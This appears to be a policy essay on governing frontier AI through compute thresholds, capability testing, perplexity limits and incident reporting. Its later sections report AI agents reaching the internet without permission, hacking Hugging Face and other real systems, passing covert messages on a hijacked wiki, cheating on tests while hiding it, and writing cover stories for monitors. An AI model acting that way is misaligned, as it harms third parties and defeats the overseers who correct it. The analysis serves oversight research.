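Crossing the European threshold triggers duties. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes a much stricter system, in which nobody may cross the threshold. He wants governments to keep this restraint as an option.

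The regime has six parts. States prohibit training runs above a compute threshold. They move all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Equipment there checks for prohibited training and for tampering with the monitors. States track chip production so that new chips go only to these data centres. They restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on training general-purpose models more efficiently. Finally, each state enforces these rules at home and lets other states verify that it does.

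People could keep using existing models, which makes the regime easier to accept. But the regime works only if nobody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model yet. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, so controlling its use would require monitoring very small clusters too.

Barnett doesn't choose a number for the threshold. His regime builds on an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits are very strict, since GPT-4 used twenty times the permitted amount. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the agreement with two other proposals that set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵.

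Barnett then lists fifteen developments, or "pathways", that could take this option away, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers defeat the monitoring equipment | States lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Threshold | | Distributed training; research restrictions fail | Algorithmic progress; new methods and more computation during use |
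| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run autonomously |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; states don't punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

The right-hand column contains nothing about hardware. Even if monitoring equipment failed, states could switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm that they were off, although the states would lose the benefits of existing models. By contrast, once a better training method is widely known, nobody can remove that knowledge. Barnett also expects tracking new production to be easier than finding chips that makers have already sold, which is a reason to start a registry early even if no one ever agrees on a ban.

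Much of this monitoring is unnecessary for a government that only wants to be informed. Barnett himself says that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit rules based mainly on liability or on reporting of companies' safety results.

### How a threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

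Suppose the cheapest dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, and a government bans runs above 10²⁶. This gives it a tenfold safety margin. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the margin lasts

t = log 10 / log r years.

A tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years if the annual rate of change is threefold, and about 0.6 years, or less than seven months, if it is sixtyfold. A hundredfold margin only doubles these times, and it requires banning runs one-tenth the size from the start.

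The same progress makes data centres harder to find. If a dangerous run takes 100,000 H100s today, it will take 10,000 after one of these periods, which is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. After two periods, it will take 1,000. Two periods would be a little over four years at the slow rate and just over one year at the fast rate, not counting any improvement in the chips.

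A range from 3 to 60 is too wide to plan with. The estimates also concern AI ability in general, while the computation needed for a particular danger, such as designing a weapon, may fall faster or slower. Some of the progress may come from large experiments that a ban would stop. Still, even under the slowest estimate, a government has to revise its threshold every couple of years.

This is why the regime restricts research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Officials might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This is more practical than it sounds because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. The monitoring would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

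Distributed training also weakens the threshold. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so developers usually put them close together with very fast connections. But developers are now publishing methods that need less communication. If these become good enough, someone could spread a prohibited run over many small, legal clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Monitoring smaller clusters would bring many more ordinary computer users under surveillance, and a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

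A developer can also use more computation after training. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one go, but might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The first model would reach the American threshold, while the second would be well below the European one. None of the compute thresholds the paper surveys attaches any duty to inference.

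The hundredfold gap in this example is only illustrative. Barnett also suggests that the problem may be limited, because a model that needs a huge amount of computation to become dangerous may have to run in a large data centre that officials already monitor. That monitoring would help against someone running millions of copies of a model, but less against someone who needs a single good answer and can wait a month for it.

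### Can law rely on training scale?

Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in January 2025 that these problems threatened most of the law on frontier AI. Lawmakers had assumed that better models come from larger pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. While that held, regulators could track scarce chips and energy, predict roughly how good the next model would be, and concentrate on a few rich companies.

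By then, though, several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and the supply of good training text was limited to perhaps 300 trillion tokens worldwide. Caputo argued that if progress came from reasoning instead, it would be harder to judge a model's abilities from the scale of its training, and more companies might reach the frontier. The law would then become less effective just as new risks appeared.

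As a safeguard, the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate models below the 10²⁵ threshold. Caputo doubts this will help much in practice, because the Commission has limited staff and the threshold gives it a clear cutoff for which models to examine.

The best reply is that a threshold only has to identify which companies to examine. Belfield agrees that regulating abilities directly would be better, but people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release. Computation can be estimated before training, and few companies use enough of it to cross a high threshold. *Beyond Training* criticizes thresholds but also considers them a "useful pre-screen". If a harmless model crosses the threshold, officials waste some time testing it.

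This answers Caputo's objection for the leading developers, at least for now. They tend to use any computing power they save through better methods to train better models, so they stay above the threshold. The United States also still has only five main developers, nearly two years after Caputo wrote. The answer is much weaker for smaller developers, because one of them might match last year's most dangerous model with a tenth of the computation without officials noticing.

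Belfield expects the computing-power threshold to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems, while Koopmanschap and Barten say it must fall to keep covering the same dangerous abilities. Both are right for their own purposes, but a single threshold can't serve both. A government could use a high, rising threshold to decide which models get the most thorough testing, and a lower one to decide who must send a short notice. Barnett's ban doesn't allow this flexibility, because its threshold has to stay below the computing power of every dangerous training run. As training methods improve, that threshold must fall towards the computing power of ordinary businesses and universities.

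## Testing what models can do

Counting chips can show that a developer had the means to train a powerful model. To find out whether the model can hack into a water utility, someone has to test it on a similar task.

A test for a dangerous ability starts from a threat. Suppose officials worry that a criminal gang with a stolen password to a company's network, but no skilled hackers, could use a model to do the rest. Testers can't try this on a real company, so they build a practice network with realistic flaws. They decide which tools the model gets, how long it can work and how many attempts it has. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, or the number of steps the model completes. Someone then has to judge how much the model would help a real gang, allowing for the differences between the practice network and a real one, and people who agree on the score can still disagree about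 this.

### A 32-step break-in

AISI has built a practice network called "The Last Ones" that fits this threat well. The model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 computers and has to take it over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

In 2026 AISI ran this test on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it set up a programme to secure critical software against such attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level problems in a set of shorter hacking exercises, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety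 Institute*.

A criminal whose attack succeeds only three times in ten can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the security team. AISI's practice networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result therefore supports the claim that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly guarded network once someone had given it access, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could take over a bank's network.

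Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's hacking abilities, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

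### What the tester can see

A tester who can only send questions and read answers has the same access as a customer. This is enough to show that a model has an ability, for example when it breaks into the practice network. But if the model refuses, the tester learns about its safeguards and very little about what it could do without them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post about the Anthropic model of that name, inferred that AISI had only this shallow access. It warned that users, who have far more time and can use techniques invented later, might find dangerous abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

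With the safeguards off, a low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested, because refusals no longer explain it. The tester learns even more from the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If the model gets stuck at step 22, this text may show that it had the right plan and ran out of time, or that it had no workable plan. The first case is much more worrying, though the score is the same. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text can be informative because developers train reasoning models to work through problems in it before they act, so some of the actual reasoning happens there.

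However, what a model writes can leave out important things. AISI searched its hacking tests for cheating, meaning actions outside the scope of the task, such as exploiting a flaw in the test itself. Every model it checked tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention this in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore need a record of what the model did as well as what it wrote, or they may credit it with an ability it doesn't have.

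Full access to the weights allows the most thorough test. The tester can train the model further on hacking problems to see how good it gets, and can study its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If the model still fails after all this, the tester has fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability, at least for now. CAISI can run these tests on DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published models without permission. For a closed American model, CAISI's access depends on what the developer agrees to or the law compels.

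### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A successful test shows that a model has an ability, but a model can also fail because the testers didn't bring the ability out. Google DeepMind once set out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, claiming that a model was unable to scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) repeats DeepMind's own caveat that failed tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do. Luck is part of the problem, because if a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, about one in nine tests of ten attempts each will have no successes.

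Results also depend heavily on the setup. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures, from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.) The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the adapted one matters more to a government worried about misuse because it is closer to what skilled and determined users could achieve. A law that applied to any model scoring above 80% would cover Astra if it used the adapted setup, but not if it used the standard one.

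Test results also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit, according to the news site The Decoder. The average of 22 steps therefore partly reflects the limit AISI chose. Governments also make these choices differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no consistent international baseline for testing, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, so a British score and an American one may not be comparable.

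Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once the leading models all score near the top, a test can't show which is more dangerous or by how much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. ARC-AGI-3 became less useful faster, though the best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026.

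Even a good test result goes out of date. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. That alone isn't strong evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second practice network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI concluded that updating an existing model can noticeably change estimates of what the best models can do.

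Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and favours a system built on inquiry. Models can also hide ability or effort. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ways to detect this.

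Testing is still useful despite these weaknesses. AISI's result gave defenders good reason to repair their networks, whatever the model's exact success rate. The weaknesses matter most when a developer or an official uses a low score to justify doing nothing.

### Will current methods keep working?

In May 2026 AISI published a study of how people's ability to oversee AI could degrade. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from developers, governments, universities and nonprofits. The study covered testing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

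AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* finds that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Developers combine several of them, so if a model behaves well in a test, its chain of thought or actions may still reveal a problem. But these techniques depend on features that future models may not have, and AISI doesn't think the emerging alternatives are mature enough to replace them.

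The study identifies more than twenty pathways by which oversight could degrade, and AISI groups them by the source of information they threaten:

- **Behaviour:** tests work less well as models get better at recognising and gaming them, which is already happening.
- **Chain of thought:** developers may switch to designs that reason in hidden internal states instead of readable text.
- **Internals:** researchers can partly interpret activations today, but future models may represent information in ways that people can't follow.
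- **Memory:** changes in how systems store information could make it harder to oversee.
- **Honesty training:** a model trained to be open with its overseers may be open only in situations like those in training.

The second group probably matters most. *Loss of oversight*, a summary of the study, calls the chain of thought the most informative signal now available and says it is under significant pressure. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will become dominant, whether "honeypots" (staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave) produce meaningful evidence, and whether watching a model's actions would be enough if its reasoning became unreadable.

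These are expert opinions about the future, and the number of pathways doesn't show how likely any of them is. The study's most practical point for governments is that nobody routinely tracks many of the features that oversight depends on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing. Fixing this would take little effort. For every new model, an official could ask the developer whether the model still reasons in readable text and how often it recognises tests, then compare the answers with last year's.

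### OpenAI's proposal: track perplexity

So many tests are becoming less useful that it would help to have one measure that stays useful. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

Suppose the text has *n* tokens, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

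L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower values are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have L = 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to just over 45%. Over the same period as this seemingly small change, the models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and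 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A government might therefore be able to use perplexity to anticipate new capabilities, but not to identify which ones to prepare for.

The warning may be short. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data from OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. However, the new rate is based on few models and a small set of test data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but doesn't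 rule it out.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

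A big advantage of perplexity over a compute threshold is that it reflects progress from better training methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts them below the American threshold. This weakens the argument that leading developers will stay above compute thresholds because they use whatever they save to train better models.

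### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main weakness of a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

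Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on loss would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best models did. If that holds for the leading developers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it holds, especially if a cap pushed those developers to put all their effort into the remaining methods.

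Comparing loss across developers' models is also tricky because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the word is 2.08. Another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still gets a probability of 1/8, but the loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and they are right that measuring loss per character would remove most of the problem.

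Perplexity can also mislead when the tokens match, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer a series of questions with two possible answers each. One always gives the right answer a probability of 55%, so it always picks correctly, and its loss is 0.60. The other gives the right answer 99% nine times out of ten and 1% otherwise, so it is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.47. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model won't always have the lower perplexity. A developer near a limit could exploit gaps like this by deliberately making its model's score slightly worse while barely affecting the abilities it cares about.

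Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify them. These measures would cover much more of what matters, but the capability score would come from benchmarks, which become less useful over time and give results that depend on the test setup, and perplexity has both problems to a lesser degree.

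Most of Kaplan's objections are to using loss as a limit, and they are weaker if a government only wants to be informed. Developers have much less reason to manipulate a number that doesn't restrict them, and Kaplan says loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A sudden fall in loss could prompt officials to prepare harder tests while reinforcement learning is still under way. But officials would need to trust the number, and each company now measures loss on its own private data. To check it, a government would have to keep a secret set of text and run it through each new model inside the company, months before the public knew the model existed.

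## Monitoring unreleased models, incidents and everyday use

Tests before release make most sense if the danger starts with release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking. Tests before release also miss everyday use, as Data & Society objected.

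### Models that only the company uses

A developer's newest model is usually its most capable, and staff may start using it with fewer safeguards than customers would get. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also think the gap between internal and public models may widen as developers use AI to speed up their research.

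Anthropic described one such model, "Model 2", in August 2026 and reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks, and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. A government that tested only models about to go on sale would not test Model 2.

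*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates in which many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

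Mills's sources are anonymous and the story contains no test results, so outsiders can't check how serious the problem is. The claim about ability is easier to believe than the claim about control, because an unreleased version of Claude had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. If the companies start keeping their best models to themselves, a testing programme tied to release dates will cover only the weaker ones.

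### What a developer could report

Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, proposes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) regularly running developers' existing pre-release tests, perhaps every quarter, on the best model inside the company. Regulators already oversee what happens inside laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals, as well as the products that leave them.

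Arnold and Llerena also favour regular reports, partly because developers then have less reason to rush an assessment before a launch. They add that the law should set minimum requirements for the assessments, because a company that only has to report its findings could otherwise assess less.

Deciding which model to test is harder than it sounds. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, only a small number of staff used the model mainly responsible, which was about the same scale as the already public GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that picked the largest or most widely used internal model could have missed it. Its training was more unusual than its size, since OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). Developers might therefore need to list every model above some level of ability and state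 what they trained each one to do.

Reports could also cover how the company uses its models in AI research. Officials might ask how many experiments agents run without a person's approval, and whether the agents can change the code that trains the next model. If they can, the next large improvement in ability could come sooner than expected from past trends.

A section on security would describe who can copy the weights and how a company isolates its agents. The risks include break-ins by the company's own agents as well as theft. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company could send a summary and let officials check the rest on site, to keep the details from spies.

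Barnett's *The Closing Window* also proposes that developers report their stock of hardware. Knowing how they divide it among uses would help too. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its chips for internal agents in spring and 40% in autumn, with no new product in between. An official would then have good reason to ask what the agents are doing, which the figures alone don't show.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

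The July incident began with smaller problems in May. During training runs, some of OpenAI's agents got tasks that required files they couldn't access. They started using an internal software service as an improvised message board, leaving notes for one another. By May 26, some agents had accessed the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

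On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The software service crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. When OpenAI's hacking tests resumed on July 7, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still hadn't realised how significant the message board was.

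Agents got back onto the internet on July 8. They were looking for the answers to their test, which seemed likely to be on Hugging Face. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it alerted the authorities before anyone had established whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face described the attack publicly on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate activity inside their own network. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public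 about it on July 21.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said the company had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The dates fit both accounts, because OpenAI found the strange behaviour on its own network but connected it with Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public. The announcement also called the main model "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. A government that relied on first reports would need to ask for corrections.

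About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observations in May and the discovery on July 20. A duty to report near misses, such as agents getting onto the internet against the rules, could have applied at the start of that period, whereas a duty to report harm would have applied only at the end. But someone would still have had to consider the event worth reporting, and in June the staff on call didn't think it was worth stopping a test.

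The authorities therefore learned of the attack from the victim, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it from a company blog post. Toner complains that people know about the case only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no current policy on frontier models would have required them to tell even a government. European Commission officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported for Reuters. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

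The AI Office later sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month.

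OpenAI's investigation also found a likely contributing cause. In some training runs, agents were rewarded after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can teach a model to do it again. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. Testing the finished model might reveal the habit, but tracing its origin requires training records, so only the company could have found this cause.

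### The German wiki

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

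OpenAI did send the Commission an incident report, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had arrived but wouldn't say when. The delay matters because EU law requires prompt reports of serious incidents. However, it isn't obvious that this was legally a serious incident, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended, and promised a framework within weeks.

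OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems", but the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Informal contact can keep officials informed, but it doesn't give them a standard record to compare with later incidents.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic told the affected organisations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

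The review was quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew that the test machines had internet access. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. The post describes notices to the victims, Irregular and the public software library involved, but doesn't mention any to a government.

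Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while gathering transcripts in August for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four.

In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and had asked it to break into a fictional target.

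| Model | What it did to real systems | How it reacted to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Wrote that the company was real, and continued |
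| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Wrote that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | Stopped, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation |

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made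 such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

An authority that receives an incident report within days may therefore get an honest account that is wrong about the cause. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The ones that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

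Both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, so some of their most dangerous activity had less protection than an ordinary customer's session. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been building up its monitoring of internal agents but had overlooked evaluations. For most evaluations, it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Toner's quarterly tests would add more tests of this kind, which would need strong isolation and someone watching.

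A government that runs its own tests doesn't have to wait for a company to tell it what went wrong. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI staff had the records from the start and reported the incident on August 4.

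### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain why the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack would have to meet all of these conditions, and it is arguable whether it met each one.

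Their main complaint is that without the details a report should provide, nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or show a failure of safety or security. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice and give a full account later.

European law is unclear for a different reason. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is uncertain how the Act applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The model mainly responsible for the OpenAI incident was unreleased, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale. That makes it harder to argue that the exemption covers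 the whole incident.

The more broadly an incident is defined, the more unimportant cases companies would have to report. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for a closer look, and the second stage found only the same four serious incidents. An authority that demanded every flagged transcript would learn very little from them. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, which seems sensible for minor events. Officials could follow the monthly rate of forbidden internet access and ask for full accounts of only the worst cases.

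### Following a model into everyday use

Most AI use happens in offices, schools and homes, where no test team observes it. Monitoring that use involves more than collecting complaints. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the CAISI report that Data & Society cited, covers everything from incident monitoring to field studies, in which researchers observe how people use a system in its normal setting.

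Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to join up three kinds of information:

- **Integration:** which products use a model, and in which industries. The company that hosts the model on its servers usually has this.
- **Use:** what people do with a product, such as ranking job applicants. The product's developer usually has this, and the host may see some of it.
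- **Impact:** what happens to people as a result. This comes from incident reports, surveys of the people affected and statistics on things like employment.

Combining complaint counts with usage records can change what the figures mean. Suppose 500 people complain about hiring software that is built on one model and ranked 10 million applicants, while 50 complain about software that is built on another and ranked 20,000. The second has a tenth as many complaints but fifty times the complaint rate. If the host's records show that a welfare agency also uses the second model, officials know to check that agency next.

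Stein and colleagues compare this with drug safety. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with data on the whole population, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. The comparison is useful but a little optimistic, because a patient knows which pill they took, while a rejected applicant may not know that a model ranked them. Surveys and field studies can find some of the people who would not think to complain.

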